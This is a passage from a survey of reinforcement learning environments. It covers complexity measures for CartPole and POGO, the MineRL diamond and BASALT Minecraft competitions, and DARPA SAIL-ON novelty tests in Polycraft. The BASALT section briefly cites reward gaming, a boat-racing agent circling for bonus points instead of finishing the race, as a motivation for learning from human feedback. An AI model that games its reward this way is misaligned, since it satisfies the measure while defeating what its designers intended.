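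### An attempt to measure complexity

It is common to assume that these environments form a ladder, with CartPole at the bottom, then Atari, then the shooters, and Minecraft at the top. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, which they first presented at a 2022 workshop, proposed a way to compare such different domains. They separated intrinsic complexity, which belongs to the environment and the task, from extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent and its skills. They suggested three kinds of measure:

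- Dimensionality is the number of possible states and actions, and the length of the sequences needed.
- Sparsity concerns how rare successful sequences of actions are.
- Heterogeneity, which they later called diversity, is how much variety the agent has to deal with.

The proposal also distinguished complexity, which describes the space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge a particular novelty poses within that space. It did not rank any environments, and its only worked results came from CartPole with altered gravity.

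A longer follow-up, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, calculated values for several domains, including CartPole and a version of POGO with trading partners and a competitor. One of its measures comes from the study of board games:

$$\text{game-tree complexity} = \log_{10}(b^d) = d \log_{10} b$$

Here $b$ is the number of actions available at each move and $d$ is the number of moves in a game. The result is roughly the number of digits in the count of possible games.

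| Measure | CartPole | POGO |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | 2 | 43 |
| Moves per game, as used in the calculation | Up to 100 | 500 |
| State-space complexity (log₁₀ of the number of states) | 6 | 60 |
| Game-tree complexity | 30 | 817 |
| Share of action sequences that succeed | 0.117 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, for fetching wood from one tree |

POGO's figures are far higher than CartPole's, as expected, but some of the figures depend heavily on the inputs. CartPole has a million states because Doctor and colleagues divided position and angle into 100 values each and the two velocities into 10 each. Making every division ten times finer would raise the state-space figure from 6 to 10, still far below POGO's 60. CartPole's game-tree figure is much less stable. It rises from 30 to about 151 with the 500-step episodes of the current Gymnasium version, although the same simple policy balances the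 pole for either episode length.

Doctor and colleagues gave no values for Atari, VizDoom or DeepMind Lab, but their formula can be applied to Atari. An agent that makes 12 decisions per second for five minutes makes 3,600 decisions. With 18 actions, the game-tree complexity is 3,600 × log₁₀ 18, or about 4,500. That is more than five times the figure for POGO, so this measure reverses the expected order of complexity. The main reason is that an Atari agent makes many tiny movements, while one POGO command can craft a whole item.

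The sparsity figures are also hard to interpret. For the wood-fetching example, Doctor and colleagues put the agent 12 moves from a tree and allowed it exactly 13 actions. Only 792 of the 43¹³ possible sequences succeed, so an agent choosing at random would almost never get the wood, but the figure overstates the difficulty for an agent that can see the tree and walk to it. The CartPole figure understates the difficulty because it relies on an approximation in which a push to one side cancels a push to the other. In the real task, random pushing almost never keeps the pole up for 200 steps.

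The best check on the measures is an experiment within CartPole. Doctor and colleagues raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, a change that had cut the average performance of deep Q-networks by about half. The share of successful sequences barely moved, from 0.117 to 0.112. The diversity of the observations fell from 20.6 to 17.6, which would suggest an easier task. If the measures barely change after such a large change within one environment, they are a poor guide to differences between environments.

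Pereyda and Holder (2020) took a more practical approach in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*. They trained many neural networks of different sizes and estimated how large a network had to be to reach each level of performance. By this measure, CartPole was the easiest of five domains, but the other four were image classification datasets, so the result doesn't show how the games rank by difficulty either.

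The assumed ranking therefore has little numerical support except at its two ends. It also equates the complexity of a world with the difficulty of the tasks in it. Doctor and colleagues themselves imagine a forest with a million trees and a thousand useful objects, in which the agent only has to chop down one tree. The number of possible states is astronomical, but the agent can simply walk to the nearest tree. None of these measures counts how many parts two tasks have in common, which also matters for lifelong learning.

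### The case for smaller environments

Pereyda and Holder's other CartPole experiment shows how easily results can be explained in a small environment. They varied the force of each push from 1 to 20 and kept everything else fixed. The measured complexity rose steadily with the force because a stronger push makes it easier to overcorrect. When a Minecraft agent returns from a cave without a diamond, the failure is much harder to diagnose. The agent may have aimed badly, lost its furnace, dug in the wrong place or never learned the recipe for an iron pickaxe, and the researcher needs a separate test for each possibility.

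Experiments are also faster to repeat in small environments. Tomilin and colleagues ran each COOM method ten times on eight tasks of 200,000 steps, which comes to 16 million steps per method. At the speeds that Malagón and colleagues measured, one copy of VizDoom would simulate that many steps in about two hours, and one copy of MineDojo in about 62 hours. If only simulation took time, a researcher could do 29 runs in VizDoom in the time one run takes in Minecraft. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the VizDoom result would be about five times as precise. That is a big advantage in comparisons like those in COOM, where methods often differ by a few hundredths.

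A faster simulator saves less time when training the network takes most of the time. COOM's four-task sequences took 16 or 17 hours for 800,000 steps, or about 13 steps per second, although VizDoom can produce thousands. If each of those steps took one step of the simulator, running at MineDojo's speed would add only about three hours. Petrenko and colleagues saw the same effect at much higher speeds. With learning included, VizDoom fell from 38,100 observations per second to 18,900, while DeepMind Lab fell only from 6,100 to 4,600. Slow simulation slows training most when an algorithm needs many steps and does little computing on each. In their paper on *MINESTUDIO*, a software package for building Minecraft agents, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2024) still name the slow MineRL and MineDojo simulators as an obstacle to reinforcement learning.

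Some researchers have tried to reproduce Minecraft's structure in faster environments. Craftium, built by Malagón and colleagues, uses Luanti, an open-source engine for block worlds. It ran at 2,747 steps per second on the same machine where MineDojo ran at 72. *ARM-FM* (2025) used Craftium for a task in which the agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, in a new world every episode. Crafter simplifies further, reducing the world to two dimensions. *CrafterDojo* (2025) found that a fast version of Crafter ran and reset much more quickly than MineDojo.

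These substitutes keep generated worlds and dependency chains, the features that matter most for transfer, but they lack the videos and wiki pages that Minecraft's players have made. *MineDojo* collected 740,000 YouTube videos and about 7,000 wiki pages about the game, and an agent can learn how people play from such material before it takes its first step.

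## MineRL and the diamond competitions, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, began a series of public contests that moved Minecraft agents from small rooms to ordinary generated terrain. The contests ran on MineRL, which extended Malmo with a standard Python interface, a fixed list of tasks and a large dataset of human play. The dataset first appeared in *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019).

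In Malmo, researchers wrote their own missions in XML, so two groups studying how agents gather wood could easily end up with different tasks. In MineRL, one line of Python loads a task by name, and researchers run the agent with the same commands as in CartPole. MineRL's developers also fixed bugs in Malmo and made training faster, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin et al., 2020).

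### Recording human play

A demonstration is a recording of human play that an agent can learn to imitate. MineRL's demonstrations came from volunteers who found its game server on ordinary server lists, consented on a web page and installed a plugin. They chose a task and earned in-game money in proportion to their reward.

The plugin saved the messages between the player's game and the server, not video. The researchers could replay these messages in a fresh copy of the game to reconstruct everything the player had seen and done. They could also redraw it with different textures, lighting or camera positions. They released four versions of the dataset, combining two image sizes with two sets of textures. Each version has over 60 million steps, drawn from 1,002 sessions of play. A step contains the image, the player's inventory and health, and the keys and mouse movements for one tick of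 the game.

The dataset covers six tasks and free play.

| Task | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Navigate | Reach a goal near a point 64 blocks away, with a compass |
| Treechop | Collect 64 logs, starting in a forest with an iron axe |
| ObtainCookedMeat | Cook the meat of a given animal |
| ObtainBed | Make a bed of a given colour |
| ObtainIronPickaxe | Make an iron pickaxe, starting with nothing |
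| ObtainDiamond | Get a diamond, starting with nothing |
| Survival | Anything; there is no set goal |

Guss and colleagues tried several standard methods on the two easiest tasks. The reinforcement learning agents trained for about 12 million frames. Behavioural cloning used only the recordings, training a network to predict what the human did in each situation. The agents' scores below come from their best 100 consecutive episodes, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

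| Method | Treechop | Navigate, reward only at the goal | Navigate, reward for getting closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.8 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Deep Q-network | 3.7 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| Deep Q-network, first trained on recordings | 4.2 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Median human | 64 | 100 | 164 |

The deep Q-network collected no more wood than random play. Recordings helped on every task tested. Cloning worked far better for chopping trees, while reinforcement learning with a head start from the recordings worked far better for navigation with frequent rewards.

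### The ObtainDiamond task

The contests' main task was ObtainDiamond. The agent starts at a random place in a random world with an empty inventory. At every tick it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of the relevant items it is carrying. It can press movement keys, turn its view by any angle, attack, and place, craft or smelt items. If it has the ingredients and, where necessary, a crafting table nearby, it can craft an item with one command instead of arranging the ingredients on a grid.

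An episode ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 time steps, which is 15 minutes of play. This limit is tight, since Baker and colleagues' skilled players typically took longer, although they were making diamond tools, which requires a few more steps. Making an iron pickaxe is much easier. Guss, Codel and colleagues noted in their plan for the first contest that iron is 20 times as common as diamonds and that humans usually make the pickaxe in under ten minutes.

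The agent earns a reward the first time it gets each of the twelve items on the way to a diamond.

| Item | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
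| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An agent that stops at a stone pickaxe scores 67, or 99 if it has also built a furnace, which the pickaxe doesn't require. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe must have obtained every earlier item, so it scores 547.

The contests ranked agents by their average score over 100 or 200 episodes, which is hard to interpret because the rewards rise steeply for later items. An agent that makes a stone pickaxe but no furnace in every episode averages 67, while one that makes an iron pickaxe in one episode out of eight and collects no logs in the others averages 68. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) explained in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the organisers wanted to favour agents that came close to a diamond over agents that reliably collected the early items.

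### Rules meant to favour general methods

The MineRL organisers tried to stop teams from winning through greater computing power or code hand-written for the game, as often happens in such contests. In 2019 an agent could train on at most 8 million frames from the game, about 110 hours of play. This allowed only 444 full-length episodes and was one twenty-fifth of DQN's standard training run on a single Atari game. Teams could also use the human recordings.

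Teams submitted trained agents in the first round and only their training code in the second. The organisers ran that code from random weights for six days on fixed hardware. They also deleted large files, which could have hidden a pretrained network, and used textures that no team had seen, so a method that depended on the usual colour of tree trunks would fail.

The rules banned hand-written policies, such as code that switched to crafting once the agent had a certain number of logs. But teams could still simplify the list of actions by hand, and Milani and colleagues found that teams put a lot of effort into this.

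The 2020 contest, described in *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021), banned hand-made actions such as "walk forward for 2 seconds". Teams also couldn't add rewards for approaching anything that looked like a tree, though they could reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

To enforce this, the organisers disguised the actions and the inventory. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe how they did it. One network, the encoder $g$, turns each action into a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1 that has no readable meaning. Another, the decoder $f$, turns the list back into an action. The organisers trained the pair to minimise

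$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[d(f(g(y)),\,y) + \text{Hinge}(g(y), Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{Hinge}(f(z), X)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a real action, $X$ is the set of valid actions, $Z$ is the set of permitted codes and $z$ is a random code in $Z$. The distance $d$ is small when decoding returns the original action. The hinge terms penalise anything outside the permitted range, so a code containing 1.2 adds a penalty of 0.2. Together, the distance and hinge terms ensure that every action has a code and that practically every code produces a valid action. The organisers disguised the inventory in the same way and changed the codes for the second round.

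A team could no longer write "craft planks" into its program, because it didn't know which numbers represented that action. Most of the leading teams got around this by sorting the disguised actions in the human recordings by similarity, typically into 100 or more groups, and letting the agent choose among the groups. The agent could then use the actions humans used without anyone knowing what they were. One team, NoActionWasted, found that with too few groups, some rare but important actions disappeared.

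### Scores and methods

The table gives the two best teams in the final round of each contest.

| Contest | First | Second | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS, 61.61 | mc_rl, 42.41 | None |
| 2020 | HelloWorld, 39.55 | michal_opanowicz, 13.29 | None |
| 2021, research track | X3, 76.97 | WinOrGoHome, 22.97 | None |
| 2021, introductory track | WinOrGoHome, 645.55 | X3, 442.38 | 21 in WinOrGoHome's 100 episodes |

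In 2019 the winning team's agent, CDS, came within two items of a diamond in at least one episode. Like the other teams in the top four, CDS used hierarchical learning, with one policy choosing among others, as in Tessler and colleagues' controller. CDS also kept the human recordings in a separate replay buffer and adjusted how often the agent trained on them.

The runner-up team trained its agent only on recordings, never in the game itself. The team improved the method after the contest and reported the results in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020). Its best agent scored 74.5 on average, though the textures differed from those in the contest. This agent made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of episodes but an iron pickaxe in only about 1 per cent. It typically failed by getting stuck in a region without trees, or underground without enough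 materials to continue.

Amiranashvili and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, which makes their results more informative than a leaderboard. Replacing the small network from DQN with a much deeper one raised the average score from 27.9 to 49.7. Adding mirror images of the recordings, with left and right turns swapped, raised it from 28.8 to 49.7. They also found that prediction error was a poor guide to skill. On recordings the network hadn't seen, the error rose during training while the score in the game was still improving, probably because different people play so differently. Even an agent trained only on recordings therefore has to be evaluated by having it play the game.

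Scores fell in 2020, when the organisers introduced the disguise. The original winner, cit-ec.de, scored 72.51 but was later disqualified for breaking the rules, which left HelloWorld in first place. HelloWorld split each episode into stages according to the reward collected so far, trained a separate policy for each stage and used another policy to choose among them. michal_opanowicz, third before the disqualification, used only recordings, and its agent usually got no further than sticks or a crafting table. The organisers' standard methods did worse still, scoring 2.94 at best.

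In 2021 the organisers kept these rules for a research track and added an introductory track with almost no restrictions. Teams in the introductory track could write behaviour by hand, see the real actions and train for as long as they liked. X3 won the research track with another hierarchical method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning. Its average score of 76.97 was still below the 99 points for making a stone pickaxe and a furnace.

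The introductory track produced the first diamonds in any MineRL contest. The team WinOrGoHome chose 20 actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed its own rewards. Its agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, which is more than 300 times the research track's limit and equal to about four years of play. The agent found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, and those episodes account for about half of its score. The others averaged about 400 points, so the agent often got as far as iron.

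In its introductory entry, X3 programmed everything except chopping trees, which it left to a learned policy. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of episodes and found a diamond in 10 per cent. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that some tasks are easier to program and others are easier to learn. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent has to craft a table, put it down, face it and give one command. A programmer can write that in a few lines, but a learning agent sees the sequence at most once per episode, so it has few chances to connect the steps. Finding a tree and walking to it is hard to program, but an agent gets plenty of practice at it.

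Both leading teams entered both tracks, so their results give a rough idea of how much the restrictions lowered scores. X3 scored 442 without the restrictions and 77 with them, while WinOrGoHome scored 646 without them and 23 with them. The introductory track allowed both hand-written knowledge and longer training, so these scores don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

Kanervisto and colleagues gave two other reasons for the slow progress in the research track. The limit of 8 million frames may have been too strict for such a long task, and MineRL's slowness made it hard to try many settings. They acknowledged that the restrictions had limited active participation to a small group of skilled researchers.

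### BASALT: tasks without a reward function

An agent can collect all the available reward without doing what the designer wanted. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Some tasks, such as building an attractive house, are hard to write a reward for at all. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a second series of contests with tasks of this kind. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks.

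Each task came with a short English description and a set of human recordings, but no reward function. The four tasks were to find a cave; to make a waterfall and take a picture of it; to build a pen in a village and lead two animals of the same kind into it; and to build a village house in the local style without damaging the village. The game has no camera, so ending the episode with the waterfall in view counted as taking the picture.

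People compared the agents in pairs by watching videos of both attempting the same task in the same world. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these judgements into a score for each agent. As Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

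Here $x$ is the agent's rating on one task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the teams' ratings on that task. The lower limit of 1 keeps the scores of nearly equal agents close together. Without it, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 would turn a trivial rating difference of 0.1 into a full point.

In 2021 the top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the organisers' behavioural cloning agent averaged −0.21. The winner, KAIROS, used a good deal of hand-written code to connect two trained networks. One network learned from about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things such as caves, water and animals, and the other learned to walk around as humans did. One hand-written rule ended the episode when the first network detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave.

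None of the top teams collected human feedback while their agents trained, although the contest was meant to encourage this. NotYourRL, which came third, trained a network to predict which of two clips was better, using automatic labels that always marked human clips as better than agent clips. The network was right over 80 per cent of the time, but rewarding the agent with its predictions produced no visible improvement, so the team left it out.

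In 2022 the teams could start from VPT, a large network that OpenAI trained on videos of people playing. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report that every agent could now move around the world competently, so the agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The table compares the best agent on each task with the better of two human experts. The times are averages from the recordings.

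| Task | Time humans took | Best agent | Better human | Behavioural cloning | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 60 s | 0.56 | 2.52 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Make a waterfall | 84 s | 1.21 | 2.42 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Build an animal pen | 119 s | 0.28 | 2.52 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| Build a house | 391 s | 1.11 | 2.34 | −0.42 | −1.16 |

The winner, GoUp, was best at every task except finding caves. It used VPT for walking, separate networks to detect targets such as animals, and scripts for the parts people could describe exactly. UniTeam, which was better at finding caves, looked up the most similar moment in the human recordings and copied what the player did next.

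Human judging let the organisers accept almost any method, but Shah and colleagues thought that another round of judging could well reorder the top three teams of 2021. The scores also depend on which agents took part, so GoUp's average of 0.73 in 2022 doesn't show that it was better than KAIROS in 2021. The judges called 80 per cent of comparisons a draw in 2021, but 27 to 44 per cent in 2022, depending on the task. Better agents may have made the choice easier, although the organisers had also switched from contractors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

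*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the contest material into a permanent benchmark. It contains 13,928 videos of human play with 26 million image-action pairs, and 3,049 comparisons that took the judges 273 hours. It covers 17 agents: 13 from teams, a behavioural cloning agent, a random agent and two human experts. Researchers can compare new agents against these recordings without judging all the old agents again. BEDD counts 95 per cent of the human recordings as successful, but the test is weak because it only requires the player to have ended the episode deliberately instead of dying or running out of time.

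### One task at a time

The diamond contests measured how well a method learned one long task from limited experience, in worlds the agent had never seen. That is harder than most Atari experiments, in which the agent trains and plays on the same levels. But the contests didn't test lifelong learning. Outside the introductory track, the organisers trained the finalists' agents themselves and barred networks pretrained on Minecraft data, so an agent couldn't bring skills from an earlier round. They also never had an agent return to an earlier task. BASALT had four tasks, but teams submitted a separate agent for each.

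Forgetting was an issue even within the single task. NoActionWasted trained its 2020 agent to imitate humans, then with reinforcement learning. It added CLEAR, the replay method from the DeepMind Lab experiments, to protect what the agent had already learned. The contest score doesn't measure how well CLEAR did this.

A few results are weak evidence of transfer. Amiranashvili and colleagues improved performance on the iron pickaxe task by a large margin when they added Treechop recordings to the training data. But gathering wood is the first step in making the pickaxe, and the agent trained on all the recordings together, so this is closer to extra practice at part of the same task. In 2021 the team SneakySquids built its agent from GPT-2, a language model already trained on text. The agent learned faster and scored higher than similar networks trained from scratch. This is a proper test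 of whether earlier training helps, but that training was on text, so the result isn't evidence of transfer between Minecraft tasks.

MineRL could have supported a better test of lifelong learning, but the competitions never required one. Guss and colleagues showed that people seeking a diamond collected many of the same items, in much the same order, as people seeking an iron pickaxe, and they expected the dataset to become useful for lifelong learning. A researcher could train an agent on Treechop, then ObtainIronPickaxe, then ObtainDiamond, compare its learning speed at each stage with that of a new agent, and retest it on Treechop at the end.

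Researchers also changed the rules of these fixed tasks in their own experiments. Milani and colleagues complained in *BEDD* that many claims to have solved ObtainDiamond relied on giving the agent the full game state, designing its actions by hand or simplifying the game. Such changes are easy to miss in a table of scores. For example, *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) used a version of Treechop with the same world every time and a maximum of four logs instead of 64. The paper describes the changes clearly, but its scores can't be compared with those from the original task.

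In their account of the 2020 contest, Guss and colleagues acknowledged that their rules did not disguise the images and that teams still knew they would be playing Minecraft. This knowledge influenced the teams' designs, including the popular choice of hierarchical methods. The organisers suggested also retraining each method on a different environment with similarly disguised actions, but the 2021 contest again used only Minecraft.

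## Testing agents on unannounced changes to the world, 2019 to 2023

The MineRL contests put agents in unfamiliar worlds, but the rules of the game never changed. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out to fund agents that can cope when the rules change without warning. Its announcement said that AI systems could beat the best human players at Go and chess but adapted poorly to the changing conditions soldiers face, such as an enemy's surprise moves or unfamiliar terrain (DARPA, 2019). A month later DARPA issued a call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019). The programme began that November and was due to end in 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020).

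### New rules, new maps and new tasks

SAIL-ON calls an unannounced change a novelty. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for reasoning about physics, gives the programme's definition of a novelty as a situation that violates stated or unstated assumptions in the agent's model of the world.

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, make this more exact. They describe an environment as

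$$E = (S, A, H, F, G, O)$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the agent's actions, $H$ the events outside its control, $F$ the function that gives the next state, $G$ the goal states and $O$ the function that produces observations. A novelty is a function $\nu(E) = E'$ that alters at least one of the six.

A new world seed gives the agent a different starting state but leaves all six parts the same. A new task usually changes the goal, and many benchmarks signal the change to the agent, as COOM did. A novelty can change any part, and the agent has to detect the change by itself.

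Novelty also differs from ordinary randomness. An agent can learn to expect that traders in a game are sometimes too busy to trade, but it is a novelty if traders who have always been available start being busy in the twentieth game.

Doctor and colleagues list the programme's levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Teams in the programme added easy, medium and hard versions of each.

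### Polycraft World AI Lab

The Minecraft tests ran on the Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL). Goss and colleagues built PAL on Polycraft World, a modified Minecraft with over 5,000 extra materials, items and machines. They had made Polycraft World to teach materials science and polymer chemistry.

The agent is a separate program, which can be written in any language, that sends the game one text command per tick. The game returns the result, the cost of the command and whether the agent has reached its goal. A third program, the tournament manager, loads one game after another and never communicates with the agent directly.

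| Purpose | Commands available to the agent |
|---|---|
| Moving | Step one block, turn, tilt the view, teleport to a block or creature |
| Acting | Break, place, collect, craft, use, trade, interact |
| Sensing | Request a screen image, or a text description of blocks, inventory, recipes, creatures and what other actors have done |
| Reporting | Give up, or report a novelty with a level of confidence |

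Each action's cost reflects its estimated complexity. Teleporting ten blocks has ten times the cost of stepping one block, so an agent that teleports doesn't have to find a path, but the total cost of the trip is no lower. PAL keeps separate logs from the manager, the game and the agent, which helps researchers find where a failed game went wrong.

The planning task is POGO, in which the agent makes a pogo stick out of wood and rubber. Goss and colleagues wrote a planner for it that needs no training. It reads one file of rules and another that describes the current arena, then searches for a sequence of steps such as "get wood". A script turns each step into commands, such as walk three blocks, turn left and break the block. The planner can handle trees in new places, but its rules are written by hand, so a change to the game's rules can make its plan fail. Goss and colleagues report no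 success rate for the planner.

In the navigation task, HUGA (short for hunter-gatherer), the agent has to find an object in one of four rooms and carry it to a target in another. Goss and colleagues generated 1,000 versions with different passages and colours, trained deep Q-networks on 618 of them and tested them on the rest. One network searched for the object and a second took over once the agent had it. Together they succeeded in about 94 per cent of tests, with up to 450 actions allowed for each half of the task. This is a good result on new maps, but the rules were the same in training and testing.

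Later versions of both tasks are harder and include other actors. In POGO, the arena has extra rooms, traders who exchange materials, and a rival called the pogoist who competes for the same resources. In HUGA, the agent meets traps, locked doors, helpers and opponents. PAL comes with 547 scenarios across the two tasks. Each scenario has three variants of 100 games, or 164,100 games in total.

### The test procedure

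Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, tested an agent on 288 changes to the POGO task. Each change had three tournaments of 50 games:

1. The agent starts with full knowledge of the normal rules. The first 5 to 20 games follow them, although the layout varies.
2. At a point the agent doesn't know, the evaluators introduce the change. It stays for the rest of the tournament.
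3. The agent keeps trying to make pogo sticks and reports a novelty if it detects one. (PAL can also run trials in which the game tells the agent that a change has occurred, which separates detecting a change from adapting to it.)
4. The agent's score for each game is a reward for success minus the cost of its actions, or zero if it fails.
5. A control agent, a planner with no means of handling novelty, plays as well.

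Suppose the last normal game is number $k$ and the agent first reports a novelty in game $d$. If $d > k$, the trial counts as correctly detected, and the delay is $d - k - 1$ games. If $d \le k$, the report is a false alarm. The measure of how well the agent copes is called novelty reaction performance:

$$NRP = \frac{\text{agent's average score after the change}}{\text{control agent's average score before the change}}$$

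In one change, some trees are birches, and tapping a birch produces no rubber. The following scores are invented. The birches appear in game 11, but the agent taps only oaks until game 13, when it taps a birch, gets no rubber and reports a novelty. The delay is 13 − 10 − 1 = 2 games. Over the 40 games with birches, the agent achieves its goal in 30, or 75 per cent, and averages 72 points in them. It scores zero in the other 10, so its overall average is 54. If the control agent averaged 80 before the change, novelty reaction performance is 54 / 80, or 67.5 per cent.

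These figures don't show when the failures happened. An agent that failed ten games in a row and then solved the problem for good would get the same result as one that failed every fourth game and learned nothing. *NovelGym* (2024), a later platform for such tests, therefore reports the initial drop, the time needed to adapt and the final performance separately.

In the real birch test, the basic version of the agent did well or badly depending on which tree its planner chose. When tapping a birch failed, the agent did not experiment with tapping an oak, because its developers had limited such experiments to actions that involve a single object, to keep the search short. Tapping involves both a tap and a tree. A version with an added learning component unexpectedly solved the problem by chopping down every birch, which left the planner with only oaks to choose from.

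### Learning to recover: RAPid-Learn

Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, had developed the learning component earlier. RAPid-Learn combines a planner with reinforcement learning, and uses the learning only for the step that has stopped working:

1. The planner makes a plan from the known rules, and the agent follows it.
2. If an action does not have its expected effect, the agent starts to practise that step by trial and error.
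3. While practising, it favours new objects, new actions and the action that failed.
4. Once it succeeds reliably, it stores the new behaviour, returns to the plan and uses the stored behaviour whenever the same action fails again.

The reward during practice depends on whether the agent can still finish the task:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1000 & \text{if it reaches a state from which a plan leads to the goal} \\ -350 & \text{if it gets past the failed step but no plan can reach the goal} \\ -1 & \text{for any other step} \end{cases}$$

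The penalty of 350 discourages solutions that use up something the agent needs later, such as the last of its wood.

Goel, Shukla and colleagues tested RAPid-Learn on a 12-by-12 grid modelled on Minecraft, with the pogo stick as the goal. For comparison, they trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on the normal task until the agents succeeded over 96 per cent of the time, then let them keep learning after the change. The table shows the faster of the two comparison methods and the version of RAPid-Learn that favours rarely tried actions.

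| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Success afterwards | Transfer agent: steps to adapt | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new kind of tree gives rubber, and the tap must stand in front of it | 28,500 | 95% | Never adapted | – |
| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
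| Trees no longer give logs, only scraped planks | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 42 times faster than the transfer agents in the three cases where both methods succeeded. Much of this advantage comes from having less to learn, because RAPid-Learn practised only the broken step of the plan and left the rest to the planner, while the transfer agents had to adjust a network that controlled the whole task. *NovelGym* found a much smaller gap with a similar axe change. RAPid-Learn needed about 68,000 steps to adapt and a transfer agent needed about 114,000 when both used the same learning algorithm.

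RAPid-Learn also gave its agent information that an agent in an unfamiliar world might not get. The agent could see everything relevant, and new objects and actions came labelled, so it could tell immediately that they were new. It could respond only to changes that made an action fail, so it would ignore a helpful shortcut.

### Results in PAL

The full agent of Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues used logical rules to detect changes and repair its plans. They also tried adding RAPid-Learn, adding a network that predicts what other actors will do, and adding both. The last row is for a version that reported only what it detected in screen images.

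| Agent | Trials correctly detected | Trials with a false alarm | Novelty reaction performance | Goal achieved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 83.3% | 3.2% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| With model of other actors | 86.1% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With RAPid-Learn | 84.7% | 2.3% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| Images only | 56.6% | 34.1% | – | – |

RAPid-Learn raised success by only about two points, and each version ran through the tests once, so the difference could be partly chance. The method helped much more in four smaller tests that the researchers designed to defeat the basic agent, raising success from 0 to 59 per cent in one of them.

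The agent with both additions was the best at detecting changes but the worst at making pogo sticks. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues suspect that the two additions trigger each other. The learner's experiments alter the arena, and other actors respond. The model of those actors then classifies their behaviour as another novelty, so the agent spends even more time exploring.

Detection and success also diverged between types of change. These are results for the basic agent:

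| Type of change | Example | Trials correctly detected | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A fence blocks access to trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Relation | Traders appear in different areas | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| Environment | Wind pushes the player around | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Action | The rival trades and the traders don't | 61.1% | 94.4% |

The agent nearly always detected changed relations but made a pogo stick in fewer than half of those games. When actions changed, it often detected nothing and still succeeded. In another test, the rival began to collect diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The basic agent did well without detecting the change because its planner already mined diamonds early. A high success rate may therefore mean that a change was harmless to a particular agent, and checking this requires a comparison with the control agent on the same change.

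### CartPole and Doom under the same procedure

Mohan and colleagues used one design, HYDRA, for three agents, one each in POGO, CartPole++ and a version of Angry Birds. CartPole++ is a three-dimensional CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions. In all three worlds, each trial began with normal episodes, followed by one lasting change at an unknown point. The table compares the changes available in the simplest and the most open of these worlds.

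| Type of change | CartPole++ | POGO |
|---|---|---|
| Property of a known object | Heavier cart | Trees give more logs |
| New kind of object or actor | None | A thief steals from the agent |
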